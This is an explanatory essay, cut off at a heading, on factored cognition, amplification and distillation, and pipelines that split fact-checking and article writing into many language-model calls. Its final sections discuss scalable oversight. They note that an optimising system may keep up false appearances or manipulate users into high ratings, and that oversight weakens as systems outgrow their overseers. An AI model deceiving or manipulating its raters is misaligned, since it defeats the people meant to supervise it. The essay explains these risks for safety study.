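# Chinese-room bureaucracies: building large tasks out of many small language-model calls, and the case for and against

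## What a bureaucracy of model calls is, and where the name comes from

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces more text in reply. The simplest way to use one for a hard task is to give it the whole task at once. Alternatively, an ordinary computer program can split the task into small questions, send each to the model separately, and combine the answers. If a question is still too large, the program can split it again. The result resembles an office where each clerk handles one slip of paper and none reads the finished file. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who developed the idea at OpenAI, hoped such a system could do work far beyond the ability of any single model call while people could still supervise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted this and called the structure a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy"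 because he thought no part of it would understand what the whole was doing.

### Calls and call trees

The basic unit is the call, which is one run of a language model on one prompt, the text the model receives. Programmers use a call like a function that takes in text, returns text and keeps no memory of earlier calls. Before the call, ordinary code inserts the input into a template, which is a fixed text with a gap in it. Afterwards, a parser, also ordinary code, converts the reply into something a program can handle, such as a list, a number or a yes. The worker on a call, usually a model but in some experiments a person, sees only the prompt.

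A tutorial by Ought, a non-profit research lab, shows how calls combine, using a small question about the effect of creatine, a common sports supplement, on cognition. The first step, described in Ought's *Asking subquestions*, is to prompt the model to break the question into two to five sub-questions. Each must "stand alone", so that someone who had never seen the original could answer it. In the tutorial's run, the model returned five lines: what creatine is, what cognition is, how the one affects the other, what the benefits are, and what the side effects are. The parser then stripped the dashes from the lines and stored the sub-questions as a list.

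For execution, the program sends each of the five questions to a fresh call, all at the same time, and no call is given the other four. For recombination, the program writes the questions and their answers above the original question, as background, and makes one last call. Ought's *One-step amplification* gives the outcome next to the model's unaided answer. The unaided answer was an unqualified claim that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. With the five answers in its prompt, the model described the effect as mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding nothing significant. The second answer reads as more careful, but this is a single run, and no call looked anything up.

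Now allow two levels of splitting, as in Ought's *Recursive amplification*. The sub-question on how creatine affects cognition goes to a worker that can put questions of its own. It might ask, among other things, how much swallowed creatine reaches the brain and what trials have measured on tests of memory. Further workers answer those, the program writes the answers into the middle worker's prompt, the middle worker produces a paragraph, and only that paragraph goes up to the top. The top worker gets five short answers and no record of where any of them came from. This structure of calls beneath calls is a call tree. With five sub-questions at every split, the number of calls C at depth d is

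C(0) = 1, C(d) = 2 + 5 × C(d − 1),

since each split costs one call to write the sub-questions, one to combine the answers, and a complete smaller tree for every sub-question. That makes 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

The creatine example also shows how easily a split can achieve nothing. Asking how creatine affects cognition repeats the original question, so the worker who receives it is no closer to an answer than the worker at the top. Nothing in the code prevents this. Arithmetic is easier to split reliably. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5,019. One worker calculates 300 × 5,019 = 1,505,700, another calculates 50 × 5,019 = 250,950, and a third adds these to the remaining 5,019 to get 1,761,669. The distributive law guarantees that correct partial products add up to the correct answer, but no such law applies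 to the creatine question.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces the scheme to two operations. A "call" suspends the text the model is working on and opens a new one containing only the sub-problem. A "return" closes the new text, discards the working and passes back only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to divide the input. The system stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, and the top model never sees all of it. That model starts with little more than the input's length and opening words, then writes code, including loops, that calls further models on slices of the input. This let GPT-5 handle inputs of six to eleven million tokens (word fragments), when only 272,000 fit into a single call.

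Working systems now commonly give each sub-task its own context, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Their results suggest a reason to do this besides saving space. A model that reads the entire record of a computation can learn to rely on coincidences in it. For instance, if an intermediate value always equalled the final answer in training, the model can learn to copy that value, and it then fails when the two differ. A worker that never sees the surrounding text cannot make this mistake.

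### HCH, and the loop of amplification and distillation

Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to illustrate what a large tree might do. A person has fifteen minutes at a computer and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If each copy delegates to 100 copies of its own, the tree contains 10,101 people after two levels of delegation. Together they do about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than one person's working year, although nobody works for more than fifteen minutes.

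Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym whose form Yudkowsky suggested. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. Because the definition refers to itself, it expands into an endless tree of copies of the person, each with little time and able to put questions to further copies. In Ought's notation, H(x) is one worker's answer to a task x, and f(x, n) is the answer from a tree of workers using at most n calls; HCH is the case in which n has no limit. HCH can't be built, but Christiano offered it as the most exact definition he had of what a person would judge with all the help they could use, and he admitted that the definition had plenty of problems.

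The practical counterpart is a loop with two steps, amplification and distillation, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The loop starts with a person H and an untrained model X. In amplification, H answers a question by writing a sub-question, getting X's answer, and writing another, then gives a final answer after a fixed number of rounds. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes H working with copies of X. In distillation, the researchers train X to predict H's final answer from the original question alone. The loop then repeats with the improved X.

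At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer without help. Later, H can split a somewhat harder question into pieces that X has already learned to answer, and X then learns to answer the harder question directly. Each pass in effect adds one level to the tree, though nobody ever runs more than one level at a time. A second model learns to imitate H, so the person has to do only a sample of H's work. The standard for a good answer lies entirely in how H divides questions and combines answers. There is no outside score to learn from, such as the result of each game for a program that learns Go by playing against itself.

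Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. One concerned a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another place, and asked where an item x ends up after the rule has acted k times. This question can be split because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). One can find where x is after 32 steps by asking where it is after 16, and then where an item in that place would be after 16 more. The model X learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved cases. But a short hand-written algorithm played the part of H throughout, and the researchers say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

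After training, X answers in one go, without the tree, and it may solve the task "in a totally different way" from the one H used. Someone can therefore inspect the steps in a tree of explicit calls, but not in a model distilled from one.

The tasks are kept short mainly because examples of longer tasks take longer to collect. A working year of 2,000 hours yields one example of how a person carries out a year-long project, or 12,000 examples of what a person does in ten minutes. The most demanding toy problem used 24,000 examples, which would take two working years to collect at ten minutes each and 2,000 years at a month each. Realistic tasks would presumably need many more. Yudkowsky reports the same reason for the one-day limit in the version of the scheme that Christiano described in conversation, since there would never be enough examples if each person ran for a month. Ought adds that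 a learning system can imitate only what somebody has recorded. Over a month, most of a person's thinking stays in their head, whereas a worker with a few minutes and a narrow question has to put nearly all of it into the questions they ask and the answer they give.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, Ought's name for the claim that people or models can do complex thinking through small, self-contained sub-tasks. A sub-task is self-contained if a worker can complete it without knowing what it is for. A firm that builds cars also divides its work, but everybody there knows that they are building a car. If the top-level task here is a hard physics problem, a worker further down should be able to do their part without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it concerns physics.

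A question must include everything the worker needs to answer it. "What about a soccer field?" makes sense in conversation, but a worker who sees only those words can't answer, so the question has to specify a soccer field's area in square metres. The answer must make sense to a parent who saw none of the working, and it must make clear how far the parent can rely on it. A book is too long to include in a question meant to take ten minutes, so Ought uses pointers, labels that each stand for a piece of text. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. For example, a worker who receives "What is #1 * #2?" can ask another worker whether #1 equals 1 without looking at the number.

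Designers often relax the rule. An exercise in Ought's tutorial has the reader pass the parent's question down to the sub-questions, and Yang, Srebro and Li describe a variant in which every worker sees the original problem as well as its own part. These additions make the worker's job easier, but they also lengthen the prompt and make success weaker evidence that thinking divides into self-contained pieces.

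The factored cognition hypothesis says that the workers themselves, with a few minutes each, can find a good way to divide a problem nobody has yet solved. It is easily confused with a weaker claim that has been proved. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that the saving in context can be exponential. If each call has room for S tokens, and S is at least the length of the input, a tree of calls can carry out computations whose running time is exponential in S. In one of their proofs, the tree simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each call holds the input and a few tokens that specify which step of the computation and which position on the tape it has to work out. A tree of small workers can therefore run any program, but somebody must already have the program, and the workers need not understand it.

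The training loop does not require a very good division of the task. Christiano and colleagues require only that a person with several copies of X do better than one copy alone, even if ten copies together are just a tenth better than one. In their example, a person choosing between two designs for a city's public transport asks which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness divides into the needs of particular groups of riders, likely demand, and delays; demand divides again into present use, corrections for faulty measurement, and trends. Any of these answers may help a little. Combining them still takes value judgments, such as which risks to accept, and the researchers hope that X learns those along with the facts. Nobody ran this example. The researchers' main evidence that such coordination can work comes from human organisations,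 though their members generally have more than ten minutes to work and know what the organisation does.

### Searle's room and Yudkowsky's name

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes other slips back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is answering, but Searle understands none of the writing and doesn't even know that the slips coming in are questions. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room.

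Christiano's scheme needs thousands of people rather than the one man in Searle's room, so it is closer to some older thought experiments, several of which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes in its entry *The Chinese Room Argument*. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In a 1974 talk, Lawrence Davis proposed a system of telephone lines and staffed offices that would carry out the functions of pain. In 1978, Ned Block imagined giving every citizen of China a list of phone numbers and having them call one another in the pattern in which a brain's neurons fire.

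The name comes from a conversation that Yudkowsky (2018) recalls in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He had pressed Christiano to say what the tree would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of others, "with nobody having any concept of the global picture". Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, and Christiano seemed to find the term amusing and perhaps not unfair. This is Yudkowsky's recollection, but Christiano commented throughout the same document. He accepted most of its account of the difficulties, rejected its account of what he then believed, and did not dispute the story about the name.

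Yudkowsky mentions only Searle, and uses the room for nearly the opposite purpose. Searle held that neither the man nor the room as a whole understands Chinese. Yudkowsky grants that the room as a whole may understand it, but worries that the man would then have no say in what the room does, such as what it orders from a restaurant.

Christiano replied that a system made of well-meaning workers could indeed end up pursuing something none of them intended. He traced the disagreement to "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. The two sides still disagree about whether workers who never see the whole task can do hard thinking at all. They also disagree about three other points. The first is whether anyone can contain the errors. In a tree of 37 calls, any call can go wrong, and a mistake low down can reach the top even if the workers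 above it do their own jobs properly. The second is whether a person who has read every step and found nothing wrong therefore knows what the whole system is doing. The third is whether dividing a task is worthwhile when one strong model could do all of it. Christiano, who devised the scheme, wrote in 2018 that even a tenfold slowdown would leave it "almost totally doomed".

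## Two pipelines worked through: checking facts and writing an article

No call in the creatine example looked anything up, but pipelines for practical work search the web or an encyclopaedia between calls. Two kinds are well documented. One checks the facts in a finished text, and the other writes an article from a title. Fact-checking is easier to divide among separate workers, because most claims in a text are true or false regardless of the others. An article has to be coherent as a whole, which is harder to achieve when the worker writing one section cannot read the others.

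### Checking the facts in a text

A fact-checking pipeline takes a text and returns a verdict on each factual claim in it. In the outline below, the brackets after "call" hold everything the worker receives, and the arrow points to what it returns.

```
check(text):
  claims = call(text)                  -> a list of single claims
  for each claim, in parallel:
    alone = call(claim, text)          -> the claim, rewritten to stand alone
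    found = nothing
    repeat 3 times:
      query = call(alone, found)       -> one search query
      found = found + search(query)       (ordinary code, no model)
    verdict = call(alone, found)       -> supported, refuted or not enough evidence
  return call(claims, verdicts)        -> a report on the text
```

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) quotes a model-written biography of Mary I of England, which includes a sentence about her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeding their father in 1547. The splitting call receives the whole biography and might turn this sentence into three claims: that Edward VI was her half-brother, that he succeeded their father, and that he did so in 1547. Nobody could check the last claim without the biography, because it doesn't say who "he" is or what he did. The rewriting call receives that claim and the biography, and returns "Edward VI of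 England succeeded Henry VIII in 1547".

No later call receives the biography. Each query call gets the rewritten claim and the results of earlier searches, so it can look for what they missed. The verdict call gets the claim and the search results. The merging call gets the list of claims with their verdicts, but not the evidence.

For a text with 40 claims, the program makes 1 call to split the text, 40 to rewrite the claims, 160 to check them (three queries and one verdict each) and 1 to merge the results:

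1 + 40 + 160 + 1 = 202 calls.

The program can work on all 40 claims at once, so a user waits only about as long as seven calls take one after another.

If each verdict is right 95% of the time, on average two of the 40 will be wrong, and the output won't show which. How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. If 36 of the claims are true and 4 are false, the pipeline will on average reject 1.8 of the true claims and accept 0.2 of the false ones, so about a third of the claims it rejects are true. That is acceptable if an editor rechecks every rejected claim. A percentage score is also fairly accurate, since on average 86% of the claims pass when 90% should. But a rule that passes a text only if all its claims pass would fail a perfectly accurate 40-claim text about seven times in eight, if the errors are independent.

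### How accurate the checkers are

Min and colleagues set the pattern in 2023, at first with people as the workers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators looked the facts up in Wikipedia. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all facts in y),

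and a system's FActScore is the average over all the texts it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. The researchers went below the level of the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. PerplexityAI packed 41 facts into about 150 words, so a text with 40 claims can be a very short one.

Checking by hand cost $4 a biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One call splits the text into facts, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another call labels each fact "True" or "False". The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in this overall score, so it can be close even when many individual judgments are wrong. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a weaker model,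 but most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances, which raised its overall scores. The weaker model made mistakes in both directions, and its overall scores were closer to the human ones for two of the three systems.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), it breaks a text into atomic facts, sends a series of queries about each one, and judges from snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each result. VeriScore (2024) checks only claims that a search could settle. FastFact (2025) searches less by relying on the model's own memory where it can. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems with a new one that checks whole sentences and examines a sentence's parts only if its structure is complicated. In this comparison, all the systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small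 model from 2024.

| System | Units checked per text | Calls per text | Sentences that got a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 125 | 96% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 45 | 74% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 17 | 23 | 44% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 26 | 81% | 64.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of supported sentences that a system accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The counts of units and calls come from texts of about 465 words, and the two right-hand columns are averages over three collections of texts. One system extracted 94 claims and another extracted 34 from the same texts, so the designer largely decides what counts as a single claim. The system that divided the texts most finely was also the least accurate, though the systems differ in other ways too. All of them limit the number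 of calls; SAFE made about 1.3 calls per claim by this count, compared with five in the 40-claim example.

Biographies are easy to check because one encyclopaedia passage often settles a claim. Huang and colleagues tested checkers on 621 sentences from 15 deep-research reports, the long, cited reports that some AI systems write after searching the web. With GPT-4.1 as the worker, SAFE classified 55.9% of the sentences correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims. Evidence for a technical claim rarely fits into a snippet, and this kind of checker tends to answer "unsupported" when its search fails.

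DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, got 83.4% of verdicts right with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, which still leaves about five wrong verdicts in 40. It is still a pipeline of separate calls, but the calls receive much more text. One reads the entire report to work out what the claim means there. Others summarise whole documents, then write follow-up questions to recover details that the summaries left out. If there still isn't enough evidence, the program searches again. Checking a claim this way costs $1.16 with GPT-4.1, or about $46 for 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of five reduces the cost to 30 cents a claim and the accuracy to 77.9%.

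These figures may somewhat overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the benchmark's labels come from specialists who had reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn, two of them versions of DeepFact-Eval. Huang and colleagues warn that such revisions can tune a benchmark to a checker's tendencies. The specialists had doctoral-level training, but when each worked alone on reports in their own field, they gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers. After the reviews, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. On two older sets of claims, which other researchers had labelled, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 82% to 85% of the time. Huang and colleagues examined the disagreements, found many of the labels doubtful, and estimated its true accuracy on these sets at 93% to 95%.

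### What splitting loses

Splitting strips context from a claim, and the rewriting call has to restore it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) sets two competing requirements for this step. The claim should make sense by itself, and the rewriter should add as little as possible. If the rewriter adds too little, a verdict call may look up the wrong person. If it adds too much, such as a profession or a date to show who is meant, the verdict depends on that detail as well. *DnDScore* (2024) explains that the method Gunjal and Durrett recommend uses two calls. The first lists the ambiguous expressions in a sentence, and the second rewrites the sentence with that list in its prompt. In the 40-claim example, the extra step would bring the total to 242 calls.

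This part of the pipeline now works well on simple texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 encyclopaedic texts. One claim misstated the source text, and another 13 made no sense without it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that flags a sentence when the surrounding text does not settle which of several plausible readings is right. The source text implied 99% of the claims Claimify extracted. Claimify was also the least likely of the methods compared to drop context that decides the verdict.

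However, even faithful splitting may not improve the verdicts. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check claims against a document, with each claim either whole or split into two to four pieces. Splitting hardly changed its accuracy but cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain this. On one collection of claims, splitting raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with completeness, by 0.06 when each piece came with its own evidence. The gain almost vanished when every piece came with the same evidence as the whole claim. On another collection, where the pieces had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered the score by 0.07. So the benefit seems to come from the separate searches that splitting makes possible.

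Sub-questions can also draw attention away from the point. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), dividing claims that contain numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some of the questions dealt with side issues and the model's reasoning followed them. Splitting also had little to add, because sampling several answers to the undivided claim already covered its different aspects.

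Leaving sentences whole avoids some of this damage. Wang and colleagues compared their system, which does this, with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both had judged, and found no significant difference in balanced accuracy (73.8% against 74.4%). When the systems also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, their system did better, at 57.1% against 51.8%.

The same researchers tested a fix, a second round of searching for the parts of a sentence that the first round's evidence had left open. A model call rewrote each such part as a full claim, using the original sentence for context, and the program searched again. This raised the share of unsupported sentences the checker caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences it accepted from 95% to 89%. Doubling the number of search results without a second round reduced the share of unsupported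 sentences caught to 11%, so searching for the rewritten claims evidently mattered more than the extra evidence. A simple rule that sent only structurally complicated sentences to the second round cut its use from 59% of sentences to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy.

### True statements in a misleading text

A checker that judges claims one at a time can pass every claim in a text that misleads as a whole. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built such texts in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model divide each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up in the new order. In the true version of one story, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version has the same events, but the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence.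 Human readers checked a sample of the texts and confirmed that in nearly all of them the events were intact and the meaning had changed.

The automatic version of FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, could not tell these texts from the true summaries. Given one of each, it scored the true one higher 50.45% of the time, no better than chance. The same model scored 64% when it read the source and summary whole, which is still poor. Dividing the text had removed the order of events, which was the only clue. The researchers then built an evaluator that also checks whether the events come in the same order as in the source, and it beat the other piecewise methods by over 8%. An added check can therefore recover some of this loss, but only if its designer anticipated which relation between the claims matters. Checking the order of events would not reveal, for instance, that a text has joined two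 true statements with an unjustified "therefore".

Shared names can cause a similar problem. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that open models such as Llama-chat combine facts about different people with the same name into one biography. Each fact is true of somebody, so FActScore counts it as true. A corrected measure designed for ambiguous names scored four widely used open models more than 10% lower.

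Omissions are even harder to detect. The biography of Mary I mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she regained it and became queen. Min and colleagues use this example to show that FActScore does not penalise omissions. The splitting call can list only claims that the text contains. Another call could detect the gap if its prompt listed what a biography of Mary ought to cover, but a person or an earlier call would have to draw up that list from another source.

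### Writing an article

The second pipeline is based on STORM, which Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. STORM does most of its work before it writes anything. The outline below follows STORM except for the last line, which adds the fact-checker from above.

```
write(topic):
  related    = call(topic)                        -> topics of similar articles
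  viewpoints = call(topic, their contents lists)  -> kinds of writer
  for each viewpoint, in parallel:
    notes = nothing
    repeat up to 5 times:
      question = call(topic, viewpoint, notes)    -> one question
      queries  = call(question)                   -> search queries
      answer   = call(question, search(queries))  -> an answer with sources
      notes = notes + question + answer
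  draft   = call(topic)                           -> an outline from memory
  outline = call(topic, draft, all notes)         -> a better outline
  for each section of the outline, in parallel:
    text = call(its headings, matching sources)   -> one section with citations
  article = call(all sections)                    -> the article without repeats
  summary = call(article)                         -> the opening section
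  return summary + article, check(article)
```

The pipeline uses different viewpoints because a model told only to ask questions about a topic asks basic ones. An event planner, for example, would want to know about transport and the budget for the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics. Shao and colleagues used five viewpoints and added a writer for the basic facts, which makes six simulated conversations. With five rounds each and three calls a round, research takes up to 90 calls. The other steps before the final check take 14 calls for an article with eight sections. The final check would take about 3,000 calls for a 3,000-word article, which contains some 600 claims at SAFE's rate of about one for every five words, with five calls a claim. If 95% of the check's verdicts are right, about 30 of the 600 are wrong.

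Within a conversation, each question follows from the answers before it. In Ought's tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) note that running sub-questions in parallel is fast but prevents any answer from influencing the next question. When Shao and colleagues made the model write the same number of questions all at once, the number of different sources fell from 100 to 40, and the outlines covered fewer of the headings in the human-written articles. Without the outline, the articles mentioned only about half as many of the names that occur in the human versions.

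Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 of STORM's articles with articles from a simpler pipeline that also worked from an outline. They preferred STORM in 26 of 40 comparisons. They rated 70% of its articles as well organised, against 45% of the simpler pipeline's, but found them no easier to verify. Seven of the ten said the articles sounded emotional or not neutral, a tone picked up from the source web pages. A check using Mistral 7B, a small model, found that the cited pages supported 85% of the sentences. The unsupported sentences came mostly from improper inferences and careless paraphrase, and rarely from invention. Editors also objected to connections between facts that no source had made, an error that checking each fact separately would not catch.

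For systems of the past year, accuracy depends heavily on the model and on the amount of searching. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports and compared each sentence with the page it cited. The links almost always worked for the leading models, and over 80% of the pages were on the right subject. But the share of sentences that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers raised the number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

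The test is too strict for a fair comparison with STORM's 85%, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts doubtful cases as failures. That strictness is less likely to explain the fall with more searching, since the rules stayed the same. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model given more material more easily mixes up which source contained what. If so, that is a reason to give each worker less to read.

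### What separate writers lose

STORM's section writers work at the same time without seeing each other's text, so two of them can easily explain the same event or give different dates for it. Another call then reads the joined sections and deletes repeats. However, a model that reads a complete report often overlooks subtle repetition, according to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025). That paper proposes giving each call two paragraphs and asking how much they overlap. Comparing every pair of k paragraphs takes k(k − 1)/2 calls, or 1,770 for a report of 60 paragraphs. *Nomad* (2026) compares whole sections instead, which takes 45 calls for ten sections, and compares only a sample of pairs if the report is long. The judge also lists the repeated content, so another call could use the list to remove it.

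Contradictions need a different repair. *TVIR* (2026) uses one call to read the entire report and count the places where it contradicts itself. The call's instructions rule out judging whether the statements are true. Such a call can find that two sections give different dates for the same event, but the program has to go back to the sources to decide which date is right.

*CogGen* (2026) tries to prevent this problem. Each section writer receives the outline of the whole report and its own part. A reviewer call then reads the complete draft and proposes changes to the outline, which the system accepts only if the reviewer finds a clear improvement. The shared outline can settle which section covers what, but not a date or definition that two writers later choose separately, so the system depends on the reviewer to settle those.

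Merging can add errors of its own. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used small models to split biographies into claims and merge the claims back into prose. If both steps had been faithful, every fact in the result would have been true, but only 94.4% or 92.7% were, depending on which model wrote the original biographies. In five of the 20 faulty cases the researchers examined, the merging call had added made-up information. Two of the three models considered for this step also tended to leave claims out.

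A subtler loss occurs when many findings are combined into one conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. Part of the evidence supports the conclusion, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. One report in the study described three techniques that each make a model cheaper to run in some settings, and concluded that using all three ensures low delays at any scale. The evidence in the report's sources did not cover using them together.

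To measure smoothing, the researchers used a call tree. One call extracts the report's main conclusions. For every conclusion and every cited document, one worker looks for support and another for qualifications and counter-evidence. Further calls sort these findings by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading. About a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, as did about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85% and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. The judge is probably too severe, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags at 3 or more. The large differences between systems are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

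The conclusions were misleading partly because the models read few of their sources in full. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were snippets of typically 585 characters, too short to include most of a paper's caveats. Telling a model to match its claims to the evidence is of limited use when its prompt lacks those caveats, and this instruction alone helped Sonnet 5 somewhat and Luna hardly at all. Supplying the full documents without the instruction made a modest difference to both. With the documents and the instruction together, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

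Singha Roy and colleagues also tried a revision call, which rewrote finished reports without searching again. When the prompt contained only the report, revision raised Sonnet 5's score on an expert-written marking scheme by 1.1 points. The gain was 9.7 points when the prompt also included all the cited documents, and 12.0 when it instead included just the passages that the workers for and against had picked out, which were a fifth as much text. For Luna, the gains were 0.4, 4.1 and 4.4 points. Reports revised with documents or passages became two to three times as long, while those revised without them became about one and a half times as long. The extra length may account for some of the improvement, and the marking scheme measures overall quality, not smoothing specifically. Still, the passages, chosen by workers who had each read one document with one conclusion in mind, were at least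 as useful for revision as the complete documents.

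## The case for: small, readable steps that people can supervise

The pipelines for checking facts and writing articles divide a task because it is too long for one call, or because a narrow question leads to a better search. Christiano and Ought wanted to divide tasks so that people could supervise AI work that nobody could judge from the result alone. Their argument has four parts, which do not all apply to the same system.

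### Combining safe workers without adding danger

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said he calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want. One objection to a bureaucracy of aligned workers is that the bureaucracy itself need not be aligned. Christiano never claimed that it would be, but in his replies in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system" and does not appear by magic.

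Optimisation here means searching through many possibilities for whatever scores highest. It becomes harmful when the score differs from what people want. In Christiano and colleagues' example, users' reported satisfaction is a fair stand-in for long-term benefit, but a system that maximises it hard enough may keep up a false appearance of good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

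Christiano's plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. As in a proof by induction, if the first agents are safe and every round preserves safety, the agents are safe after any number of rounds.

Most of the difficulty is in combining the workers' answers. Suppose the top worker asks for a thousand versions of a proposal and passes on the one it finds most convincing. Even if every worker is honest, this selects for whatever convinces the top worker, including proposals with well-hidden flaws. If the top worker instead takes one proposal, asks what it would cost, who would benefit and what could go wrong, and weighs the answers, nothing selects for persuasiveness. Christiano's plan therefore depends on this second method being enough, by itself, to make a system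 highly capable.

### An overseer who stays ahead of the model

People often train models by rating their answers, which becomes unreliable once a model knows more than its raters. Amplification is meant to improve the overseer along with the model, because each new model learns from a person working with several copies of the last one. As long as the person and the copies together answer better than one copy alone, each new model learns from a better overseer than the last model did. In toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the more important result is that the amplified system kept improving. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system, but this is normally the case when a model learns by imitation.

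Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are in some ways easier to coordinate than the members of a human organisation. The copies can work one after another if a task cannot be done in parallel. There are also no careers or office politics to manage, because training rewards each copy only for solving the problem it is given.

The overseer needs this lead to notice an action's harmful side effects that the person alone would miss. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would have a more capable agent examine a weaker one, with some access to the weaker agent's internal workings. He called this a hard problem, separate from whether amplification works.

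He described to Filan how the supervision might work. An AI system starts with some facts and derives new ones from them, step by step. A person could not judge the hundredth conclusion in isolation, but might be able to if they could see the results of the first 99 steps. The person's ratings would then train the system to report what it has established in a form that people find accurate and useful.

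Oversight appears to get harder when the overseer has no such lead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a 2025 study of four games, including the party game Mafia and a contest over hidden flaws in computer code. For any given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, the best method was debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. But with every method, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Christiano designed his loop to prevent such a gap. These results support his reason for wanting a strong overseer, but they don't show that amplification can supply one.

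### Judging steps when results come late

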